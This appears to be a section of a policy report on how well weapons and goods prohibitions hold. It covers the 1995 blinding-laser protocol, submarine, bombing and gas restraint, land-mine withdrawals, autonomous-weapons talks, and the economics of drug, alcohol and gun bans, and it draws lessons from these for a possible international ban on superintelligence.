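Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, and a strong beam can burn it permanently. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the campaign that followed. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recalls that few governments were interested at first because most thought such weapons were science fiction.

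The weapons were already under development. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them. The United States sent two types to the Gulf War but didn't use them. Its most advanced project, the Laser Countermeasure System, was designed to be mounted on an M-16 rifle and could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them, at up to $100,000 each. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use.

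Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer believe the danger was far off. The ICRC had already held four expert meetings and published a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in 1918. It also enlisted doctors, veterans and organizations for the blind, and declared that blinding as a method of warfare was illegal under existing law. In *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, Carnahan calls this declaration a striking departure from the ICRC's usual policy. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs, many previously unknown to the public.

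In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any new treaty on blinding lasers. Over the summer the Pentagon reviewed its policy, and 51 members of Congress wrote to urge a ban. On August 31 the Army's contractor won an order for the first 50 laser rifles. The next day, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and announced support for a treaty. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded the policy to protect every existing program. But on October 12 the Pentagon announced that it had canceled the laser rifle, and on October 13 a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The protocol became part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or can't be aimed only at soldiers.

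### What the protocol forbids

According to the text that Doswald-Beck reprints, the ban covers the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". The latter phrase settled a dispute in Vienna, where the French delegation had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively". Under that reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

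| Use of a laser | Status under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Firing a weapon designed to blind soldiers permanently | Banned |
| Measuring distance or guiding a bomb, and blinding someone by accident | Legal, if the army took feasible precautions |
| Dazzling a driver or pilot for a few seconds | Legal |
| Destroying the camera on a tank | Legal |
| Blinding a soldier who is looking through binoculars | Disputed |

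The ban has a gap where binoculars are concerned. A laser blinds the person looking through them, whose vision is enhanced, but leaves the glass undamaged. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental, but a government that wanted to keep the weapon could cite the ban's wording.

A party may also legally build and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which they had no time to negotiate. The conference also ran out of time for an Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about suspected violations. So the protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints.

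The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had canceled several blinding lasers but seemed to be modifying others into dazzlers. Most later complaints have been about dazzling. The United States accused China in 2018 of shining lasers at its aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes, and the Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard laser had temporarily blinded some of a ship's crew. China rejected both accusations. Neither case involved permanent blindness, so neither was a clear breach. There is no well-documented case of an army using the banned weapon since 1995, but without inspections, outsiders know little about what armies have in storage.

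### Revulsion, low value, or better alternatives?

The Pentagon gave two kinds of reason for canceling the laser rifle. Doswald-Beck quotes an official explanation that Perry wanted to lead the way in stopping the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported a more practical reason from the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon. He said civilian leaders had concluded that the gun was of little real value, and its backpack was so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else.

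Human Rights Watch had also interviewed people in the American programs and concluded that the weapons' usefulness was "very limited". Long-range guided weapons did the same job better, and a laser could blind a sniper only if it lined up exactly with the sniper's scope. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban, so it had a motive to play down what an army would lose, but the Army's behavior supports its conclusion. After two decades of work, the United States had not fully fielded a single system, and the whole planned purchase of laser rifles was about $275 million, roughly 0.1% of one year's defense budget.

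The exceptions are better evidence of why states accepted the ban than anything officials said. A range-finder can burn a retina just as a blinding weapon can, so if revulsion alone had decided the matter, the delegates could have accepted the ICRC's original proposal to ban blinding as a method of warfare. Instead, Britain and the United States insisted on wording that wouldn't expose soldiers with range-finders to war crimes charges. States gave up only the lasers they didn't rely on. Michael Matheson, a former head of the American delegation, later said that the narrow scope had helped persuade reluctant states, according to *Experts reflect on the origin, relevance, and future of CCW Protocol IV* (2022), a summary of a webinar held by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

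Armies often drop disappointing weapons without a treaty, so low military value alone doesn't explain why there was one for blinding lasers. Armies also had a selfish reason to want these lasers banned, because they feared facing them. A blinding laser is a small arm that guerrillas could buy, and an army that already has guided missiles and skilled pilots has a lot to lose from it. In the 1980s, when American officials thought the Soviet Union might deploy such lasers, one called the likely effect on morale "horrendous".

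Suppose an army gains 5 from having blinding lasers and loses 15 if its enemies have them. It is 10 worse off if everyone has them than if nobody does, but it would still gain 5 by keeping its own. This is a small prisoner's dilemma, and it disappears if public disgust makes an army lose more than 5 by keeping the weapon. All three explanations are therefore partly right. Good alternatives kept the weapon's value low, so a modest amount of revulsion was enough. The same revulsion would have done little against a weapon worth 500.

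MIRI's draft AI treaty cites the protocol as a precedent, and it is a fair one for banning something before armies depend on it. Doswald-Beck calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle, although American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. The protocol also shows how fast a great power can change its position, since the Pentagon went from sole opponent to supporter in under eight months. But the MIRI draft depends on inspections and on limits to what people may build, and the negotiators in Vienna left both out. That omission carried little risk, because a party that secretly built a thousand blinding lasers would make its neighbors only slightly less safe, whereas a single secret superintelligence project could defeat the purpose of an AI ban.

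### Submarines and bombers

The rules for submarines required navies to give up much more. Under a protocol that dozens of states, including Germany, had accepted by 1939, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats on the open sea usually didn't count as safe. A surface warship could follow this rule easily, but a submarine had no room for prisoners. It also had to surface within range of any guns the merchant ship carried, which meant losing surprise, its main advantage.

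A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war, killing more than a hundred people. Its captain apparently mistook it for a warship. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it still more dangerous for submarines to surface, and Germany abandoned its remaining limits on submarine attacks within about a year. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but didn't base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

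Support for a ban on aerial bombing weakened as aircraft became more useful as weapons. In 1899, countries meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, when balloons were nearly useless as bombers. Diplomats tried to renew the ban in 1907, after the first airplanes and large airships had flown, but France, Germany and other powers refused. Lawyers drafted new rules in 1923 to protect civilians from bombing, but governments never adopted them.

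In 1939 the only limits on bombing cities were promises. That September, President Roosevelt asked the warring powers not to bomb cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month. In the west the promises mostly held until May 1940, when German aircraft destroyed the center of Rotterdam and Britain began bombing industry in the Ruhr. In August German bombers hit London, probably by mistake, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. By 1945 a single American raid on Tokyo could kill perhaps 100,000 people. Some of this looks like a stag hunt collapsing, since each side held back for a while and then cited the other's attacks to justify its own. But after the fall of France, bombing was also one of the few ways Britain could hurt Germany.

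### Why armies kept their gas and didn't use it

Poison gas seems at first to be a counterexample to the skeptics' argument. The main powers in Europe had enormous stocks of it during the Second World War but didn't use it on the battlefield, even when they were losing. Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve gas far deadlier than anything the Allies had.

The Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas, explains little of this restraint. Italy had joined it and still sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. The United States had not joined and used no gas in the war. Japan, which had not joined either, used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops but not against the Americans. The armies that used gas did so against enemies who couldn't retaliate with gas.

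Churchill and Roosevelt both publicly threatened to retaliate with gas if Germany or Japan used it. German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve gas too, and by the later years of the war German cities were vulnerable to Allied bombers. In July 1944 Churchill, alarmed by German flying bombs, asked the military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas, and wrote that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". The chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and partly because they doubted gas would be decisive. Gas also slows an advancing army by contaminating the ground ahead of it.

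Using gas was worth little to either side once you count retaliation, so the case doesn't refute the claim about usefulness. But it does show that a weapon's value depends on what the enemy can do in return. The restraint was also limited to use, and nobody gave up their gas weapons. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, held in case the Allies needed to retaliate, and the leaking gas killed dozens of people.

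This kind of restraint could work for uses of AI that a victim can recognize and respond to, such as an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid. It would not help much with superintelligence, because the people who fear it think its makers could lose control of it during development or testing, whereas a gas shell does nothing until it is fired. Two states that each built a superintelligence and promised not to use it would already have taken most of the risk.

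### Land mines on Russia's border

Finland is a temporary counterexample. It shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia, and its military considered antipersonnel mines valuable for slowing an invasion. Finland still joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed over a million mines.

Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which showed European militaries how useful mines are. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed flexibility in choosing weapons. Finland followed in April, also citing the deteriorating security situation. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The governments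 said they would still respect humanitarian law.

The treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when that period ends has to stay in until the fighting stops. That gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for.

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometers long and lies in the far north, so mines may be less useful there. Most of the treaty's members stayed, and Finland kept the ban for over a decade, so the five departures don't show that states always abandon bans on useful weapons. They do show that a state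 can keep a ban on a useful weapon in peacetime and drop it when war looks likely, which is when an AI ban would also have to hold.

### Autonomous weapons after November 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons under the CCW for over a decade, and campaigners often cite the laser ban as a model. Human Rights Watch points out that critics had similar worries about both weapons, including the threat to civilians and the risk of proliferation. It also notes that the laser protocol protected legitimate technology.

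The convention's latest review conference, in Geneva, ended before dawn on November 21, 2026. States agreed to continue talks and "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, which may or may not be legally binding. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as having proposed such negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

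The opponents were fewer but included major arms producers. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opposed to binding rules. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had already reported the same obstacle in September. Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

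*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Magnus Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it follows the drafts closely. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and settled for an "instrument". At about 2 a.m. the text still committed states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

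Campaigners blame the convention's consensus rule, which gives each of its 128 parties a veto. The rule matters, but delegates adopted the laser protocol under the same rule in 1995, when the main opponent was about to cancel its own weapon. The opponents in 2026 are still investing in their weapons.

The war in Ukraine helps explain why. Most attack drones there need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. Better radios only partly solve this problem, so a drone that can finish its attack after losing contact is much more useful than one that can't. People still control most of these weapons. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, and activists told ABC News that fully independent strikes have happened only in a few instances. But militaries already know what the technology can do for them, as they knew with submarines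 in 1939. They didn't know this about blinding lasers in 1995.

A narrower ban would have better odds. The ICRC has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict, while only regulating the rest. Commanders already have reason to distrust unpredictable weapons, so they would give those up more readily than machines that hunt enemy soldiers. The states that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. Without the United States, Russia or Israel, such a treaty would have many members but little immediate effect on the main producers, though it might make using the weapons politically harder.

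### Does superintelligence have a substitute?

A ban on superintelligence alone would still let people use other AI, so Dasdan's table is too sweeping for that case when it lists no substitute for AI. Whether narrower systems can replace superintelligence depends on the intended use.

In science, specialized AI tools may be able to do much of what people hope superintelligence would do. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that used to take biologists months or years for a single protein. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't do unrelated tasks, such as writing an email or planning a coup. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Few fields have such a collection, and engineers have to build a specialized tool for each problem. People hope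 superintelligence would work on all of these problems, including the ones where nobody knows what data to collect.

AI companies could keep selling their current products under a ban that left existing AI alone, but they would lose the product that many of their investors are paying for.

Military advantage is harder to replace, because it depends on what the rival has. Narrow AI tools could not protect the United States from a Chinese superintelligence that could defeat any army, but if China had no superintelligence, America could defend itself with existing weapons and software. Narrower AI is therefore an adequate substitute only while the ban holds, and only for a state that wants security. It would not let a state dominate its rivals, because they would have it too.

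The formula for when a ban is stable can include the benefits of narrower AI. In the earlier example, winning was worth 10 and disaster −90, so a ban was stable if the chance of disaster was above 10%. Suppose narrower AI provides some of the medicine and wealth that superintelligence would, making mutual restraint worth 3 instead of 0. Racing is worth 10 − 100p, where p is the chance of disaster, which falls below 3 once p passes 7%. If narrower AI made restraint worth 9, the threshold would be only 1%.

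But suppose 7 of the 10 comes from dominating the other side. Narrower AI can then provide at most 3, so the threshold can't go below 7%. A government that thinks the chance of disaster is 5% would still race, even if narrower AI got better at curing cancer, because it wants to dominate the other side.

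## Ease of entry, and why bans on drugs, alcohol and firearms leak

A good substitute leaves fewer people wanting the banned thing. Whether those who still want it can get it depends largely on ease of entry, meaning how little a new producer needs to start. Ease of entry has five parts: money, skill, materials, time, and how easily the producer can hide the work.

| Product | Money | Skill | Materials | Time | Hiding the work |
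|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-distilled spirits | A homemade still | A recipe | Sugar or grain, yeast | Weeks | Easy, apart from the smell |
| Opium | A small field | Ordinary farming | Poppy seed, water | Half a year or more | Hard, because satellites can see fields |
| 3D-printed gun | A few hundred dollars | Patience and instructions | Plastic, steel tubing, springs | Days or weeks | Easy |
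| Nuclear weapon | Usually billions of dollars | Teams of physicists and engineers | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Years | Hard |

Ease of entry usually depends most on the requirement that is hardest to meet. A group with plenty of money and good physicists still can't build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium. Distilling alcohol is much easier because grocery and hardware stores sell everything a distiller needs.

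Easy entry makes a ban leak. Leakage is the share of the banned activity that carries on despite the ban.

### How enforcement attracts new sellers

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in consumption for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by about 0.5%. Demand is inelastic when consumption falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, and elastic when it falls by a larger one.

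Suppose 100 dealers supply a city with equal amounts of a drug whose elasticity is −0.5, and the police arrest 20 of them. Supply drops by 20%, and the price has to rise by 56% to reduce demand by the same amount. The other 80 dealers now earn 56% more for the same sales, and so would anyone who replaced the 20 in prison. The shortage will be over within a month or so if a new dealer can start next week, but it could last for a decade if starting takes ten years and a billion dollars. Producers can also move to another city if the police make this one too dangerous. Drug researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

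Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, work out how much enforcement raises the price. In their model many sellers compete, so the price just covers their costs, including the cost of getting caught:

P = (c + A) × (1 + θ) + θ × F

Here c is what a dose would cost to supply legally, A is what sellers spend per dose on avoiding the police, and F is the penalty per dose when the police catch them. θ (theta) is the odds of getting caught, or the probability of getting caught divided by the probability of getting away with it. Suppose a dose would cost $10 legally, sellers spend $5 on hiding it, the police seize one dose in five, and the penalty is worth $5 a dose. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the price is 15 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 5 = $20, double what it would be without enforcement.

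What happens next depends on the elasticity. If buyers took 100 doses when the price was $10, sellers used to receive $1,000.

| Elasticity | Doses sold at $20 | Change in consumption | Sellers' revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71 | −29% | $1,414 | +41% |
| −1.5 | 35 | −65% | $707 | −29% |

In the first row, the ban reduces drug use but raises the drug trade's revenue. Competing sellers make no profit on average in this model, so the extra $414 pays for smuggling, bribes and the risk of prison. A stricter ban therefore draws more resources into the trade even as consumption falls. In the second row, the same enforcement reduces both consumption and the resources going into the trade.

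Drugs probably belong in the first row. Becker and colleagues report that estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs center on about −0.5 but vary widely, because few people keep good records of illegal sales. Users of addictive drugs also respond more to price over several years than over a few months.

The economists derive a demanding test from this. With an elasticity of −0.5, preventing the sale of one more $10 dose saves the $10 it would have cost to supply, but adds about $20 to the total cost of supplying all the others. The trade's costs therefore rise by about $10, and a user also loses a dose they valued at $10. So even if policing cost nothing, enforcement would be worthwhile only if the dose did more than $20 of harm to others. Enforcement may fail this test for many drug sales, but it easily passes for anything that could kill millions of people.

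Becker and colleagues also argue that legalizing a drug and taxing it heavily could cut consumption more than a ban, since the police would only have to chase sellers who dodged the tax. This assumes that legalization itself wouldn't make many more people want the drug, and they concede the evidence on that is unclear. A tax also doesn't help if the goal is to prevent every sale.

The model compares two settled states, with and without enforcement. *The Interdictor's Lot* (Cave and Reuter, 1988), a RAND study for the Pentagon, adds what smugglers learn over time. In the 1980s, the United States was seizing far more cocaine and arresting more smugglers, yet the price of cocaine had fallen dramatically. The study's explanation is that smugglers find safer routes and more reliable partners as they gain experience, so each delivery costs them less. Newcomers will even accept losses at first,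 because experience will make them money later.

This makes it hard to judge enforcement by prices, because a falling price can mean either that enforcement is failing or only that it is adding less to the price than it did at first. It also helps explain why catching a famous trafficker often changes little. In Cave and Reuter's model, removing an experienced smuggler reduces the trade's total profits but is unlikely to affect the price if less experienced smugglers are still working.

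### Sixty years of drug treaties

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 restricts opium, coca, cannabis and the drugs made from them to medical and scientific use. It gave countries 25 years to end traditional coca chewing and cannabis use. Treaties in 1971 and 1988 added synthetic drugs and stronger measures against trafficking. Nearly every state has joined all three.

Yet more people than ever use drugs. The UN's World Drug Report for 2026 estimates that 331 million people used them in 2024. *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (UN News, 2026) puts that at 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, calls the treaty system a "staggering generational failure" and points to a 34% rise in the number of users in ten years. Population growth explains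 part of that rise, since the share of people using drugs rose by about 19%.

Cocaine is the worst case. *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (Murphy, 2026) reports that producers made about 4,100 tonnes of pure cocaine in 2024, four times as much as a decade before. ReliefWeb reports that output had already risen by nearly 34% in 2023, to 3,708 tonnes. Cocaine has also become purer and cheaper, much as it did in the 1980s.

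Most drug users run little legal risk in any one year. UNODC (2026), the UN's drugs and crime office, estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offenses in 2024. About two-thirds of those cases were for using or possessing drugs, or roughly one for every 84 users.

Tobacco use suggests that legal heroin or cocaine could find many more customers. About 1.2 billion people use tobacco, which is addictive, deadly and legal nearly everywhere, though the comparison is rough because smokers can hold down a job while smoking and heroin users often can't. Opium production has also fallen sharply over the past century. The UN estimates that the world produced around 41,000 tonnes in 1906–07, mostly in China. In 2022 Afghanistan produced about 6,200 tonnes, roughly 80% of the illegal total, which implies fewer than 8,000 tonnes of illegal opium worldwide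 for a population more than four times as large. The drug treaties don't explain all of this decline, because China's Communist government ended mass opium use by force in the early 1950s, before the 1961 convention existed, and many users elsewhere have since switched to other drugs. But the decline is too large to fit the view that drug bans never reduce anything.

### The Taliban's opium ban

In April 2022 the Taliban banned poppy growing in Afghanistan. The UN's annual surveys, which rely heavily on satellite images, show one of the sharpest falls in cultivation of any drug crop in history, followed by a partial recovery.

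| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | just over 43,000 | just under 1,500 |

The Taliban had also banned poppy in 2000 and cut the area planted by about 90% in a year, but the American invasion removed them in 2001 and farmers replanted almost at once. This time the ban held for three harvests. Growing poppy takes little money or skill, but a field is hard to hide, and one armed government controlled the land that grew most of the world's supply. Drought also helped, according to the UN's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025).

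The shortage raised the reward for breaking the ban. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) puts the price of opium at about $500 a kilogram, compared with less than $100 before the ban. At average yields, a hectare of poppy brought in roughly $17,000 in 2026, up from less than $2,700. Some farmers now hide small plots inside wheat fields or walled compounds, and others stagger their planting so that inspectors never see the whole crop at once. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares in 2026. Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that Abdul Mateen Qani, the interior ministry's spokesman, rejected the UN's figures.

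Many farmers had no other way to make a living. Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025) cites a UN finding that 85% of families in northern provinces couldn't replace their opium income. In Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), farmers describe debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, but nobody has offered Afghan farmers anything comparable.

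Production has also moved, though less than the balloon effect might suggest. Most Afghan poppy grew in the southwest before the ban, but three-quarters now grows in the northeast. Bjelica also found signs that Afghan farmers are growing poppy across the border in Pakistan and Iran. In Myanmar, poppy covered 53,100 hectares in 2025, a ten-year high (Mishra, 2025, *Myanmar*). Myanmar's output rose by about 600 tonnes between 2021 and 2025, while Afghanistan's fell by about 5,900 tonnes between 2022 and 2025, so Myanmar replaced only about a tenth of the loss. War and economic collapse in Myanmar, rather than the Afghan ban, probably explain much of that increase.

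Heroin users have barely felt the shortage yet, because traffickers have been selling from stockpiles. KabulNow (2026) quotes a UN estimate that the stocks could last until the end of 2026. There are early signs that less heroin is reaching Europe, so users may only be starting to feel the ban's full effect.

The greater worry is a switch to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl and the nitazenes, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. A chemist can make them indoors without growing a crop, and a small amount supplies many doses. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, notes that counterfeit pills often contain about 2 milligrams of fentanyl. At that dose, one kilogram is enough for 500,000 pills. Murphy reports that the number of new synthetic opioids detected rose by more than 80% in Europe in 2024 and by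 150% in Oceania. These figures count types of drug, not users or tonnes, so they don't show how much heroin synthetic opioids have replaced.

Critics of prohibition explain such switches with what they call the Iron Law of Prohibition, which holds that smugglers prefer stronger drugs because they are easier to hide. Caulkins accepts the logic but thinks people exaggerate it. American cannabis became much stronger after legalization, with the main active ingredient rising from under 5% in seized marijuana before 2000 to more than 20% in many shops. Fentanyl had also displaced most heroin in North America before the Taliban acted, so the switch can happen without a poppy ban. By making heroin scarce, the Taliban's ban could still speed up the switch in Europe and make opioid use more dangerous.

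### How far Prohibition cut drinking

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so economists have to estimate consumption indirectly. In 1991 Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from alcoholism and liver cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back within several years to about 60% to 70%.

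So Prohibition stopped roughly 70% of drinking at its most effective and 30% to 40% later. These figures are uncertain, partly because cirrhosis takes years to develop and was already declining before 1920, when many states had their own bans and the war had restricted brewing. A later study by Angela Dills and Miron attributed only a 10% to 20% fall in cirrhosis deaths to Prohibition. Still, Caulkins thinks drinking dropped substantially, as does Moore in *Controlling the Supply of Weapons to Illicit Owners and Illicit Uses* (2000), and few specialists now believe the popular story that Americans drank as much as ever.

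The partial recovery is about what you would expect if bootleggers learned like Cave and Reuter's smugglers. It was easy to enter the trade, because yeast will turn any sugary liquid into alcohol and Canadian distilleries just across the border were working legally for export. Becker and colleagues point out that most legal brewers left the business under Prohibition, and people who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

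Much of the leakage came through legal exceptions. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could buy wine for services, households could ferment fruit juice, and factories needed industrial alcohol, which gangs stole and tried to purify. Moore describes the same problem for drugs. Nobody can legally make heroin for sale in the United States, so heroin dealers need an entirely illegal supply chain. But doctors prescribe amphetamines, so dealers can either make them or divert them from a pharmacy. Legal production makes illegal use easier because dealers don't have to build their own factories.

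### Guns, which no treaty bans

There has never been a global ban on firearms. Civilians own around 857 million of them, and armies and police forces own roughly 155 million, according to 2017 estimates by the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, which forbids its members from exporting weapons they know will be used for genocide or war crimes. It doesn't limit what civilians may own. More than 110 states have joined, including China, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. In 2019 Trump announced that the country would not become a party.

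Australia outlawed most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, and bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total. Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five victims in the 18 years before the ban, and none in the next 22. Total gun deaths had already been falling, so researchers disagree about how many lives the ban saved. The law also left many guns legal. In December 2025 two attackers killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and police said one of them was licensed and owned six guns.

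Britain banned nearly all handguns in 1997, after a school massacre in Dunblane, and owners handed in about 162,000. Recorded handgun crime kept rising for several years before it fell, which suggests that many criminals had never relied on registered guns.

Cook and Leitzel (1996) argue in *"Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy"* that laws covering gun shops can affect criminals who buy elsewhere, which opponents of gun control often deny. Most illegal guns began as legal ones that somebody later stole, resold or bought on another person's behalf. If legal guns become scarcer or more expensive, so do the guns that reach criminals this way. An exception that allows some legal sales therefore supplies the black market, but also gives the government a way to restrict that supply.

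A ban shrinks the supply of guns more slowly than the supply of drugs, because guns last. A gram of heroin is gone within days, so dealers have to replace it constantly. If a country with 100 million guns stopped all sales, and 1% of its guns broke or disappeared each year, it would still have about 82 million after 20 years. A ban on new production matters much less once a durable product is already widespread.

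3D printing has also made entry easier. In 2013 an American, Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fired one shot at a time. The State Department made him take them down within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies are still online. A much better gun, the FGC-9, appeared in 2020. A German gun-rights activist designed it for people in countries with strict gun laws, so it needs no factory-made gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar built FGC-9s after the 2021 coup.

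Even so, printed guns remain a small part of the problem. In the United States a factory-made gun is easier to get and more reliable, and in countries with strict laws most people don't want a gun enough to make one. Ammunition is also harder to make than the gun. But a homemade weapon is enough for a determined individual. Japan's gun laws are among the strictest in the world and keep shootings very rare, but in 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built from metal pipes.

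### Bans that nobody bothers to break

Bans on drugs, alcohol and guns are poor examples of prohibitions in general. People remember them because they created black markets. Caulkins, who studies illegal markets at Carnegie Mellon University, looked at a much wider range of goods and calls it a myth that prohibitions almost always fail.

The United States has banned walk-behind lawn mowers without a switch that stops the blade when the user lets go. In 1988 it banned lawn darts, which are heavy, metal-tipped darts thrown at a target on the grass. Foods banned in some or all of the country include haggis, horse meat, foie gras and fugu, a poisonous fish. Caulkins points out that organized crime groups are not getting rich from any of these banned products. State bans on fireworks appear to have prevented eye injuries without creating an illegal market anywhere near as large as the one for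 cannabis.

These bans worked because demand for the banned products was weak, not because the products were hard to make. A lawn dart is far easier to make than heroin, and anyone with a screwdriver can disable the safety switch on a mower. But a permitted mower cuts grass as well as a forbidden one, and Caulkins observes that many safety rules similarly leave a safer version on sale that draws customers away. Most people who can't buy lawn darts will play something else, since nobody is addicted to them and hardly anyone would pay five times the old price. The usual sellers are also ordinary companies, with addresses, insurance and a reputation to lose, so they mostly obey without much policing.

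A large black market seems to develop only when suppliers can enter easily and buyers will pay much more than the legal price because no substitute will do. CFCs also fit this pattern, since smuggling flourished while millions of drivers had air conditioners that couldn't run on the substitutes. A ban can therefore work despite easy entry if few people want what it forbids, or despite strong demand if hardly anyone can supply it.

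Caulkins's list isn't a random sample, and he admits it is hard to know how many injuries the mower rule prevents. Some of the successful restrictions have also been politically fragile. States have lifted almost all their extra limits on consumer fireworks, and the number allowing some form of access to unpasteurized milk rose from 32 in 2004 to 43 in 2017. But the examples refute the claim that a prohibition *must* create a large illegal market. Caulkins suggests that governments should study the likely illegal market before passing a ban, much as they study the environmental effects of a new road.

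### How much leakage is too much

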